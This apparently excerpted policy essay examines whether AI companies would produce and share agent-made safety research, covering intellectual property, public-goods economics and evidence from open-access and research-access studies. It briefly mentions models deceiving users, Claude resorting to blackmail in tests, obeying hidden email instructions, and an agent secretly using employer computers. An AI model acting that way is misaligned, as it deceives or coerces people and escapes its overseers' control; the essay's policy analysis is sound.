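Suppose a US company asks an agent to find out whether its models deceive users under pressure. The agent writes 500 scenarios and a scoring program, invents a way to detect lies, and reports that the company's latest model lied in a fifth of the scenarios. Nobody edits the work. The table shows the likely position under US law.

| Part of the suite | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret, while private |
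|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and scoring program | None, because no human wrote them | None on the text or code as such | Yes, if secrecy gives them economic value |
| Lie-detection method | None, because copyright does not cover methods | Doubtful, because the employee supplied only a goal | Yes, unless others could readily work it out |
| The model's failure rate | None, because it is a fact | None, because it is not an invention | Possibly, if secrecy gives it economic value |

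A little human work could change some of these answers. If an employee chose the best 200 scenarios and organised them into a test, the company might hold copyright in that selection and arrangement, though other people could still copy single scenarios. The Copyright Office took this approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney, protecting the author's text and arrangement but not the individual images. If the employee had worked out the lie-detection method and used the agent only to program it, the employee could be its inventor. To patent the method, the company would still have to show that it was new, not obvious and more than an abstract idea.

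If the company posted the whole suite online without conditions, the suite would no longer be a trade secret. Americans could copy and adapt the scenarios. The published method would count as prior art, public knowledge that prevents others from patenting the same thing later. The company would still have a year to apply for a US patent if it could name a genuine inventor.

If the company kept the suite private, outsiders would have no general right to see it, although safety-reporting laws might require some disclosure about the results. If an employee leaked it, the company could sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement or taking a trade secret. But the company could not validly use a copyright notice to make websites remove the scenarios. It would have to rely on trade secret law, which is much harder to enforce against people who did not know the material was stolen.

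## Would companies produce and share enough safety research without a rule?

US law mostly lets a company keep its agents' research secret, so without a new rule the public sees only what the company chooses to release. Economists have argued since the 1950s that private businesses do too little research and share too little of what they learn. Cheap AI agents make a shortage of research less likely, because a company will pay for work that improves its own products, but they give it no comparable reason to share the results.

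### Why companies do too little research

In 1954, the economist Paul Samuelson set out the theory of public goods. Such a good is worth producing if the total that everyone would pay for it exceeds its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But each would gain more by letting the other pay, and a lone buyer would lose 50, so neither contributes and the station never opens.

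Richard Nelson looked at basic research in similar terms in 1959. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons to expect too little research of any kind. One is risk, since nobody can be sure what a study will find, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Arrow thought a large company could partly insure itself by running many small projects. AI agents make this much easier because they can try many methods cheaply.

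A company also captures only part of the value of its research. Arrow imagined someone discovering, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. Other inventors may then benefit by testing related metals, without paying for the discovery. Similarly, if a company published a paper showing that one kind of training data reduces deception, every other AI company would learn that similar data is worth studying.

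Arrow's remaining reason is that information costs almost nothing to share once it exists. Any price above that cost deters someone who could have used the information. Giving it away would therefore be ideal, but then nobody would have a financial incentive to produce it. A company can recover its costs by charging for a result or keeping it secret, but the better this works, the fewer people use the result. Arrow expected the shortage to be worst in basic research, which is useful mainly for further research. He concluded that governments or other nonprofit bodies would have to pay for some of it.

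Businesses spend a great deal on research. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* puts private spending at $463 billion a year and public spending at $138 billion, but argues that the total is still far too low. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public subsidies but finds that the evidence supports the general presumption that markets underfund research.

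In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still believed that patents on basic findings hold back progress, which depends on many people trying competing ideas. But he had come to think that "market failure" was too narrow an explanation for university research, because universities have their own traditions, including publishing in full. He had also learned from studying the history of the transistor that much basic research starts from practical problems. Much AI safety research is like this, since a study of why models deceive people may also improve a product. Companies have more reason to pay for it than for research with no product in view.

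### A worked example

Suppose an AI company can develop a training method that makes models less deceptive. The figures here are invented. The method is worth $0.6 million to the company in its own products, and another $0.5 million if rivals lack it, because the company can win customers from them. If the company releases it, everyone else gains $6.4 million, not counting customers who switch companies.

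| Cost of the research | Rule | Company's gain or loss | Does the research happen? | Gain to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Company may keep the result secret | 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.0 = +0.1 | Yes | 0 |
| 1.0 | Company must release it | 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 | No | 0 |
| 0.2 | Company may keep the result secret | 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.9 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.2 | Company must release it | 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4 | Yes | 6.4 |

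If the research costs 1.0, a company that must release it won't do the research unless someone pays it at least 0.4. That payment would be small compared with the gain of 6.4, but the money may be hard to raise. If 64 organisations would each gain 0.1, none would pay 0.4 alone, and each would rather let the others pay. A government or a charity may have to pay instead.

If the research costs 0.2, the company does it with or without a release rule, and the rule adds 6.4 to the total. The company loses the 0.5 it would have gained from secrecy, but this doesn't change the total, because its rivals keep the same amount from customers they would otherwise have lost.

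More generally, a company that is allowed to keep the result secret will do the research if it costs less than 1.1, while one that must release it will do so only if it costs less than 0.6. If released, the method is worth 7.0 to everyone combined. A method that costs between 1.1 and 7.0 is therefore worth developing, but no company will develop it under either rule without a subsidy, which is the shortage Arrow described.

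A release rule stops research only when the cost lies between 0.6 and 1.1. Even then, the loss may be small, because the secret project in the first row spends 1.0 on something worth only 0.6 in use. The other 0.5 that the company gains comes from its rivals. But secrets tend to get out. Arrow pointed out that using information reveals part of it and that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. If just a tenth of the 6.4 eventually reached other people, the secret project would be worth having, and a rule that stopped it would do harm.

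### What changes when research is cheap

As automation makes safety research cheaper, the main problem becomes getting companies to release results rather than produce them. Work that once cost a company more than 0.6 may now cost less, so a release rule would no longer discourage it. But the company still gains 0.5 by keeping each result secret, and it will have more results to keep secret. The searches in the August study of ten faults were already cheap enough for many companies to run for their own benefit.

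Running the agents is only part of the cost of a reliable result. Tomašev and colleagues expect ideas to become almost free while testing stays expensive, and progress to be fastest in fields where a computer can do the testing. Most AI safety experiments run on computers, which puts the field in a better position than medicine. But tests on small models, like simulations in other sciences, are best used to decide which ideas deserve a more expensive test. For example, one idea from the April study did well on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

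A company that wants to use a method will pay to test it on its own model but has little reason to test it on anyone else's. Each outside user would therefore have to pay for its own test before getting much from the release, so the 6.4 may be too optimistic for methods that depend heavily on the particular model.

People also have to write the benchmarks, look for cheating and check for anything dangerous or confidential before publication. Suppose the agents' work costs 0.2 and the human work costs 0.5, for a total of 0.7. That is more than 0.6, so a release rule would again stop the research unless someone contributed 0.1. Letting companies release unchecked results would lower their costs, but every reader would then have to check the results.

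AI agents may hardly lower the cost of research that can't be clearly scored. If people have to judge whether an argument about future AI systems is sound, they will spend as long on an agent's argument as on a colleague's, and perhaps longer. Conceptual research is also the kind that Arrow expected companies to neglect most, because it is mainly used in further research. Subsidies would help more here than a release rule.

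Cheap research can also reduce the value of a release. Suppose the 6.4 consists of 16 organisations gaining 0.4 each. If each could develop the same method for 0.2, a release would save each of them only 0.2, or 3.2 in total. Secrecy would also be worth less to the company, since its rivals would soon catch up. But this applies only to methods that outsiders know to look for and have the means to find. For example, they cannot repeat an experiment on an unreleased model, however much they spend.

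### Why companies do not simply sell their results

If outsiders gain 6.4 from a method and its owner loses 0.5 by sharing it, a sale at any price in between would benefit both sides. Arrow explained that such sales often fail because of a "fundamental paradox". Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

Strong property rights would solve the problem, because the seller could show buyers the information and still charge them for using it. But AI-made methods often lack such protection. One buyer could also pass the method on to everyone else, and a confidentiality agreement would be hard to enforce against many buyers at once.

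Buyers who cannot judge a particular safety result may offer the average value of past results. Many safety methods work well on one model but poorly on another, so that average could be low. Companies with unusually good methods would then refuse to sell at that price, leaving mostly weaker methods on the market.

AI-made research may be easier to sell than Arrow's heat-resistant metal. An independent tester could run a safety method on a benchmark and publish the score without revealing how the method works. But buyers still wouldn't know whether the method works on their own models, and a company would hesitate to sell it to a close competitor.

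### When sharing is in a company's interest

Some people expect companies to share safety research voluntarily, because one company's accident can hurt the whole industry. When a chatbot fails at a task, a rival can easily show that its own model succeeds and win the customer. But rivals will struggle to prove that their models would never blackmail someone, because such failures are rare. After one chatbot does, customers may lose trust in every AI product, and governments may impose rules on all the companies.

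This could be enough to change the decision in the worked example. Suppose an accident at another company would cost the owner of the method 100. If sharing the method lowers the probability of that accident by one percentage point, the owner gains 1.0 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it loses by giving up its advantage. If the reduction is less than half a percentage point, the owner still does better by keeping the method secret. Few companies could estimate such a small change in risk, so the decision may depend on whether the person making it worries more about accidents or competitors.

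By the same reasoning, a company will spend too little on research to prevent accidents, even if it shares everything it learns, because competitors and the public bear part of the losses from its accidents.

The argument also doesn't apply equally to all safety work. Customers notice if a model refuses harmless requests or obeys instructions hidden in an email, so a company can attract business by fixing these problems. Customers have less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of global catastrophe, because they bear only a tiny share of that risk. This makes companies more likely to share work on rare disasters than work on everyday reliability. But the two kinds of work overlap. A method that stops an agent from secretly using its employer's computers for its own tasks would save the employer money and might also prevent a disaster.

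Companies also publish because papers build their reputation and help them recruit researchers who want credit for their work. But bad results can attract hostile coverage, as Anthropic found when it reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests. A company avoids this if it runs fewer tests or doesn't report the results. Companies also leave some work unpublished because the improvement is small and nobody has time to write it up.

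Promises to be open are weak evidence of what a company will do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements about safety that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Companies can also share results privately with each other through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. That may prevent some accidents, but it leaves out universities and the public.

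### What companies publish

Companies publish a substantial amount of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers published by five large AI companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 were on safety and reliability, including 383 from the companies. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, safety accounted for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

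Other researchers draw heavily on the work the companies publish. Across all the generative AI papers, those from companies averaged 78 citations and those from universities 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities. Citations are a crude measure, since well-known companies attract attention, but they suggest that published research can benefit many people besides the company that paid for it.

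The published work concentrates on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six papers covered how AI systems influence people's behaviour, and none looked at addiction or at users forming relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame this partly on incentives. The companies hold the records of how their products behave in use, but publishing evidence of harm could hurt sales or help someone sue them.

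Commercial motives probably do not explain the whole gap, because the universities' figure was only 6%. Academic researchers rarely have access to the companies' records. The count also relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it may have missed relevant papers that used different words.

Published generative AI research of all kinds appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Its six-month embargo on some papers is consistent with this. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the fall also reflects the company's move from pure research towards products. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work had not been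 published.

Meanwhile, safety research at the main academic conferences has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three machine learning conferences.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, with one conference still to come | 999 | 8.3% |

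Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Most of the growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the study's list. Charitable funding is highly concentrated. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in ten.

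Conference papers leave out much of what companies release on their own websites. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* counted 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025. The share devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that the count missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so the fall may not be real. Another objected that AI companies publish little of their research on making their best models more capable. The safety share of their published work is therefore weak evidence of how they divide their effort.

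It is also hard to decide what counts as safety research. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) analysed 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI and found that the language of safety and risk dominated both. The web articles grouped many different concerns under "AI safety". A count based on titles, like the one of company websites, could wrongly include some of these articles as research that helps other developers make their models safer.

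Staffing is a less direct measure of how much safety work companies do. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is a rough figure from a newspaper column, and agents make headcount a poorer guide to output each year.

None of these sources shows how many finished safety studies remain private. If OpenAI's safety publications grew more slowly than its safety work in 2026, the company may have kept a larger share of that work private, but outsiders cannot check this without a list of what it completed.

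### Is AI safety a global public good?

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the economic argument to countries as well as companies. Whoever adopts safety measures bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others, so each country or company may wait for someone else to act, as happens with climate change. They argue that treating AI safety as a global public good could give governments a reason to fund it and to cooperate.

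The term "public good" fits a low risk of AI catastrophe better than it fits safety research. Everyone benefits from a low risk, as they do from a stable climate, and nobody can exclude anyone else. An unpublished training method is what economists call a club good, because its owner can keep others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods.

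Law and technology can change whether a good is public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology now lets broadcasters exclude people. A public-domain default would do the opposite, turning a private method into a public good. Calling safety research a public good therefore doesn't settle whether companies should have to release it. Supporters of the default still have to show that its benefits would outweigh the lost incentives and any new dangers.

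Unlike a stable climate, a safety method may have military benefits, because it may also make AI systems more capable or require a highly capable system to work. Countries might then want to share the safety benefits while restricting the military ones, but a single release cannot do both.

The benefits of a release would also be uneven. Most countries use AI systems built by companies elsewhere, so their researchers could read about a new training method but could not apply it to those systems. These countries would benefit only if the developers used the method. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries' use of AI for development.

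They also warn that the leading developers should not use shared responsibility to avoid their own obligations. A company could argue that taxpayers should fund its safety research because everyone benefits from safety. In the worked example, the company should receive only 0.4 towards a project that costs 1.0, because it recovers the other 0.6 through its own products. A funder would have trouble finding the right amount, since the company knows its costs and benefits much better than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate the gap between them.

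Cheap research makes some of these payments unnecessary. Economists use the term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to provide it even if no one else does. Blomquist and colleagues apply it to powerful states, but a company that can develop a method for 0.2 and gain 0.6 from using it is in much the same position. The company would do the research without outside funding, so a funder would achieve more by paying for its release.

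## What have open-access mandates achieved?

Some funders already pay for research on condition that everyone can read it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has imposed this condition since 2008. Economists have compared papers covered by the rule with similar papers outside it. They found that inventors made more use of the covered papers, while other scientists cited them about as often as before.

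### How the NIH rule works

Under the 2008 rule, scientists with NIH funding had to send each paper to PubMed Central, NIH's free online archive, once a journal had accepted it. They could still publish in a journal that charged its readers. The archive could wait up to 12 months after publication before releasing the paper, a delay called an embargo. Congress wrote the requirement into law, and by late 2024 the policy had made more than 1.5 million articles free to read, according to NIH's *The National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* (2024).

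NIH has since removed the embargo. Papers that journals accept on or after 1 July 2025 must be free to read from the day of publication, as NIH's *Public Access Policy Details* explains. The change was due at the end of 2025, but NIH brought it forward, saying in a notice that its "default position is maximum transparency" (quoted in MSK Library's *Effective July 1, 2025*).

The rule provides open access but does not put papers in the public domain. Authors or publishers keep the copyright, and NIH gets a licence to make the manuscript public. Many commenters on the draft policy wanted readers to have full reuse rights, but the draft did not require authors to adopt any particular licence. The rule also applies only to peer-reviewed papers that a journal has accepted, so it does not cover experiments that scientists never write up.

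### Inventors used the freed papers

Patents cite scientific papers on the front page and in the body. Lawyers and patent examiners add many of the front-page citations. Inventors are more likely to have written the citations in the body, which are therefore better evidence that somebody used the research.

Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, measured the effect of the NIH rule by counting citations in the body of patents. They used all US patent applications filed from 2005 to 2015, according to *The economic impact of open science*, and compared papers from before and after April 2008, with and without NIH funding. This difference-in-differences design uses the unfunded papers to estimate what would have happened to the funded ones without the rule.

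The NIH rule raised the share of funded papers that were free to read by 50 percentage points, and patents then cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often. Patent citations to unfunded research did not change. Patent citations to funded research in journals unaffected by the rule also stayed the same, which makes it less likely that the increase came from NIH funding more commercially useful work. Academic papers did not cite the funded research more often than before.

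The US Department of Energy introduced a similar rule for its 17 national laboratories in October 2014, also with an embargo of up to 12 months. *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) examined 352,721 articles published in 20 journals between 2012 and 2018. It compared articles that had at least one laboratory author with the rest. The share of laboratory articles that were free to read rose from about 60% to about 90%, while the share for the others barely changed.

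Patents cited the laboratory articles 42% more in their body text than they would have without the rule. This figure is relative to the change for the comparison articles. Raw counts can fall in both groups because newer articles have had less time to collect citations. For example, if the count fell by 50% for the comparison articles and 29% for the laboratory articles, the effect would be 0.71 ÷ 0.50 = 1.42, or 42% more. Academic citations again showed no increase.

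The estimate could be too high or too low. Probst and colleagues repeated the analysis on journals that already made their articles free, where the rule should have had no effect. Citations to laboratory articles seemed to rise there too, though the rise was small enough to be chance. If it was real, something besides free access contributed to the 42%. But the rule opened only an extra 30% of the laboratories' articles, many after an embargo. Probst and colleagues calculate that making a closed article free could have up to three times the measured effect, if the effect grows in proportion to the share of articles opened.

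### Academics cited them about as often as before

Early studies suggested that free access greatly increases academic citations. In one, computer science papers that were free online had 336% more citations than those that were not. But scientists may be more likely to post their best work, and good papers attract citations anyway.

In *Mandating Access*, Staudt (2019) used the NIH rule to get around this problem, because the rule applied to good and bad papers alike. The study compared the two-year citation counts of about a million NIH-funded articles with those of several matched sets of other articles. The results varied widely with the method, and some versions could not rule out a 46.8% increase in citations. The estimates Staudt considered most credible were much lower.

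| Who cited the articles | Estimated increase | Upper limit of the plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | No more than 3.7% | Just under 8% |
| Researchers at companies | No more than 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Researchers in poorer countries | No more than 6.5% | 18.0% |

A randomised trial gives cleaner evidence because chance decides which papers become free. *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues, 2008) reports one run with 11 physiology journals. The researchers made 247 randomly chosen articles free on publication and left 1,372 to subscribers for the first year. Over six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 23% more visitors than the rest. But nine to 12 months after publication, other papers had cited 59% of the free articles and 63% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

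Harnad, in *Davis et als 1 year Study of Self Selection Bias*, objected that one year was too short to support a conclusion and that the trial had no control for papers that authors post online themselves. Davis and colleagues had searched for such copies and found only 20. The trial was designed to detect differences of about 20%, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Staudt estimated, but the trial does make the very large effects in the early studies hard to believe. A second randomised trial, published in 2011, found no significant increase either.

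### Why inventors gained more than academics

Most academics who write papers could already read the journals through their university libraries or get a copy from a colleague. Davis and colleagues point out that contributing to a science also takes equipment, trained staff and money, and that institutions with these resources can usually afford subscriptions. They suspect that most of the extra readers in their trial do not write scientific papers.

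By contrast, half of the small businesses in one survey cited by Probst and colleagues had difficulty getting academic research that was useful to them, and 68% of Danish firms in another reported problems with access. The patent data fit this explanation. Patent holders with smaller-than-median portfolios cited the laboratories' research 49% more after the rule, while citations by those with larger portfolios showed no clear change.

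Free access did more for people who apply research without publishing any. Staudt's small estimate for company researchers covers those who publish papers, and many of them probably had journal access already, so working for a company does not seem to determine how much someone benefits from free access.

A draft paper, *The Impacts of Open Access on Scientists, Inventors, and the Public* (Staudt, 2020), followed individual articles before and after they appeared in PubMed Central. For the typical article, free access increased academic citations by at most 7% and patent citations by at most 10%. Citations of the articles in Wikipedia, which is written for the general public, rose by 16% to 45%.

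Staudt then estimated the effect on articles that were free only because NIH required it. Academic citations of these articles rose by up to 50% and patent citations by up to 190%. Most of the academic increase seemed to come from universities in relatively rich countries, where access was supposed to be good. Staudt planned to check whether it came from less prestigious universities with smaller library budgets. The 50% and 190% figures are the highest in a preliminary draft, so they deserve less weight than the published studies. But they raise the possibility that the papers authors and publishers would have kept behind a paywall were unusually useful to others.

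### Who pays for free access

Publishers wanted embargoes because libraries might cancel their subscriptions if every article were free immediately. While embargoes were allowed, authors could comply cheaply. At the energy laboratories, the rule increased the share of articles deposited free in an archive by 10.8 percentage points, and the share for which authors paid a subscription journal by only 1.1 points. Staudt found that NIH-funded papers became slightly more likely to appear in subscription journals, although some people in publishing had warned that journals might turn them away.

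Since NIH abolished its embargo, several of the largest publishers have started requiring NIH-funded authors to pay a fee before depositing a paper, according to *Public Access, Open Access, and the Need for NIH Governance*. In STAT's *Open-access fees keep NIH-funded research from public* (2026), a researcher reports paying nothing to publish in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, but says the journal charged their group $12,850 for another NIH-funded study in 2026.

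The estimated cost reported in *NIH open-access rule could cost researchers $104M a year, analysis finds* (Twenter, 2026) is well under 1% of NIH's budget, but a single publishing fee can be a serious expense for a small research team. In *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, Ryus, King and Melnick (2026) worry that fewer people will be able to afford to publish research, even as more are able to read it.

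Upstream's *Cost of confusion* argues that depositing a manuscript costs nothing and accuses publishers of misleading authors into paying. NIH's rule requires no fee. But Shaw (2026), a medical librarian at Northwestern University, warns in the guide *Ready to Publish?* that relatively few journals allow authors to deposit a paper immediately for free. Authors who cannot pay may have to choose another journal or break the rule.

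The government has not settled who should pay for publication. NIH does not let researchers use grants for fees that a journal charges only because of the access rule, according to R&D World. In July 2025, NIH promised to cap the publication costs that grants can cover, but it had not finalised a cap by June 2026. The options it put to the public ranged from a limit per paper to a ban on using grants for any publication costs, as *Should NIH restrict the use of grant funds for publication costs?* explains. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed that federal grants should generally not cover publication costs. PLOS (2026), a nonprofit open-access publisher, opposed the proposal. If the proposal took effect, the government would require immediate access but would generally not pay the fees that many publishers charge for it.

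### How compulsory sharing can delay research

Rules that make scientists share their data can give them a reason to publish later. *Open Access to Research Data* (2018) presents an economic model of this "strategic delay". A scientist who has collected a valuable dataset may be able to get several papers out of it, but if publishing the first paper means sharing the data, rivals may write the next one.

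A rule that requires scientists to share their data when they publish can delay publication. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dataset can support two papers, each worth 10 to the scientist, and that the second will take another year. If the scientist can keep the data private, publishing the first paper now and the second next year is worth 20. If the scientist must share the data with the first paper, rivals have a 40% chance of beating the scientist to the second, so publishing now is worth 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16. Holding the first paper back until both are ready reduces their combined value by 2 because of the delay, which leaves 18. The scientist therefore waits, and readers get the first paper a year later than they would have without the rule.

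Scientists gain by waiting when the expected loss to rivals (here 0.4 × 10 = 4) is greater than what they lose through the delay. They may also collect less data if they expect to share the benefits. But sharing lets other people check the results and use the data for new work, so a sharing rule could be good or bad overall. The model shows that delay is a risk, but not how often it happens in practice.

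### Do these results apply to AI safety?

An exact copy of the NIH rule would release very little from AI companies. The papers in these studies would have appeared in journals anyway, where anyone willing to pay could read them. AI companies already make most of their published papers free online. Outsiders lack access to the unpublished material, such as agents' logs.

The 42% and 12% to 27% figures are therefore poor guides to what a public-domain default would achieve. Releasing unpublished work could have a larger effect, because outsiders cannot even buy access to it, or a smaller one, because journals had already screened the papers in these studies, while nobody may have checked an agent's logs. Studies of patents, research materials and secrecy are a closer match, because they cover cases where people could not use the knowledge at all.

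A company could also easily avoid a rule that applies only on publication. Academic scientists need to publish for their careers, so few would stop publishing to avoid an access rule. But a company can profit from a result without publishing it, so a public-domain default would have to apply when the research is finished, whether or not the company publishes it.

NIH pays for the research in advance, so free access costs the scientists little unless a journal charges them a fee. The studies measured how people used the papers and did not test whether the mandates reduced the amount of research, so they are not evidence against the objection that companies would do less safety work if they had to give it away. The studies are more relevant to AI safety research that governments or charities fund.

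Like a journal publisher, and unlike a scientist, an AI company loses money when the research becomes free. Publishers kept accepting NIH-funded papers when NIH allowed a year's embargo, but introduced fees when it later demanded immediate access. An AI company that had to release its agents' work immediately might also look for a way to recover the loss.

Enforcement would also be harder. About 10% of authors at the energy laboratories did not comply with the rule, even though anyone could check which of their articles were missing from the archive. Outsiders could not run the same check on a company's agents, because they have no list of the work those agents have finished.

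The studies also measured only benefits. That is reasonable for physiology or clean energy, where most papers are unlikely to help anyone do harm. In AI safety, some of the new readers could be attackers, and a method that spreads quickly among small developers might spread just as quickly among people who want to defeat it. These studies can't be used to estimate how much that harm would offset the gains.

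The finding that free access mainly helps people outside the best-funded institutions probably applies to AI safety research too. Subscription fees kept many small businesses from using research, and missing code or an unclear licence could do the same to a small AI developer. Because of the energy laboratories' rule, the share of papers that were free to read on a publisher's website but had no reuse licence rose by 4.7 percentage points. But free access to a training method would not help a business that rents its model and cannot retrain it.

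Academic citations would also be a poor test of whether a public-domain default for AI safety research was working, since they barely changed even where inventors benefited. Patents would be little better, because AI companies seem to patent few training methods. A funder would have to check directly whether developers were using the released work.

AI companies also have an incentive to delay publication. If agents can finish the follow-up work in two days, a company that wants to do that work before publishing has to wait only two days. But a company that wants to keep a method from its competitors gains from every extra month of secrecy. A fixed deadline, counted from when the agents finish the original research, would limit both kinds of delay.

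The deadline would have to be short. Inventors still found the energy laboratories' papers useful after embargoes of up to a year, but an AI company may replace its model in less time than that.

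## What happens to later research when rights or secrecy are lifted or imposed?

Economists have also studied several cases in which the owner of a research tool, dataset or book lost control of it, and one in which a government forced inventors to keep their work secret. Later research mostly grew when access improved and shrank when it worsened. Patents on human genes are the main exception, and help show which barriers matter.

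### Mice, books and genes

In the 1980s, biologists learned to engineer mice with particular genes added, deleted or switched off, which made the animals much more useful for studying disease. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of these methods, one that produced the cancer-prone Oncomouse and another, Cre-lox, that turns off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licence required scientists to report on their experiments every year, limited the sharing of mice between colleagues, and entitled DuPont to revenue from any resulting product. Few institutions signed it. Developing a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

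In 1998 and 1999, NIH persuaded DuPont to let academics use both kinds of mice under a simple, free licence. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that breeds research mice, agreed to supply them. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations of the papers that first described 130 of these mice with citations of papers describing 2,041 others. Most of the others were made with a third method. The University of Utah had patented that method but never enforced the patent, so access to mice made this way did not change.

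Murray and colleagues allowed two years for new experiments to reach print, then found that papers on the DuPont mice gained 30% more citations a year than they would have without the agreements. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later. Most of the increase in citations came from senior scientists who had never cited the particular mouse before, whose citations rose by 38%. Citations by those who had cited it before rose by 13%, which could have been chance.

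The research also became more varied. Studies that use the same mouse normally become less novel over time, but the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows that new topics multiplied in research using the DuPont mice once access improved.

In the version of their study published in 2016, Murray and colleagues found no fall in the number of new mice scientists developed when they had less control over them. This is only weak evidence about companies, because the agreements covered only academic research. DuPont could still charge businesses, and academics who develop mice usually want publications and grants more than sales.

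A similar test for books came in 1942, when the US government seized German-owned copyrights and began licensing American publishers to reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser write in a Cato Institute brief that each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the same book again, so no publisher had a lasting monopoly. The average price of these books fell by 25%, according to the American Economic Association.

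NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018) describes how Biasi and Moser followed citations of 283 chemistry and mathematics books from 1920 to 1970. They compared citations in English-language work with citations of the same books by authors writing in other languages, who had less to gain from a cheap American edition. They used Swiss books in the same fields as a control group. Boing Boing (2018) quotes their estimate that the programme increased citations by 67%.

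A 25% discount seems small for such a large effect, but the war also made German books harder to import, so the reprints may have helped by making copies available. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) found that the cheaper books reached more libraries, including those at poorer institutions, and that citations rose most in the places that received them. Counts of new PhDs and of patents that drew on the books supported the result.

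The human genome case is closer to that of a company's private dataset. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera were both sequencing human genes. The public project released its sequences for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its data and required other companies to negotiate a licence for products based on that data. Celera's control over a gene lasted until the public project sequenced the same gene, up to two years later.

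Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes Celera had held with genes that had always been public, and followed the same genes before and after their data became free. Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The gap persisted after the data became free, possibly because scientists prefer to work on genes that others have already studied.

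### Why gene patents had little effect

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) seems to contradict the Celera study. Sampat and Williams compared human genes named in successful US patent applications with genes named in unsuccessful ones. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because the patented genes were already attracting more research before anyone patented them. They therefore also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others. Applicants get a strict or lenient examiner largely by luck, so this difference can separate the effect of the patent from the value of the gene. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research or products.

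The two results are consistent because Celera controlled its data through contracts rather than patents. Researchers who wanted to use the data freely had to accept its terms or wait, and its customers were paying largely for access to information. A patent application, by contrast, publicly discloses what the applicant has found. Sampat and Williams were in effect comparing two groups of genes whose sequences anyone could read, so their study isolates the effect of the exclusive right.

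A 1999 law allowed economists to test the opposite change, in which disclosure came sooner but the patent stayed the same. The United States had published patents only when it granted them, but under the law it began publishing most applications 18 months after filing. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The law did not affect the European patents, but it brought US disclosure forward by about a year and a half, and later inventors then cited the US patents more often and sooner.

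Inventors also seem to have wasted less effort on duplicate work. Nearly identical inventions became less common, while distantly related inventions became more similar, as if people were avoiding repetition and drawing on less closely related work. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, which also suggests that fewer of them were unknowingly repeating someone else's work.

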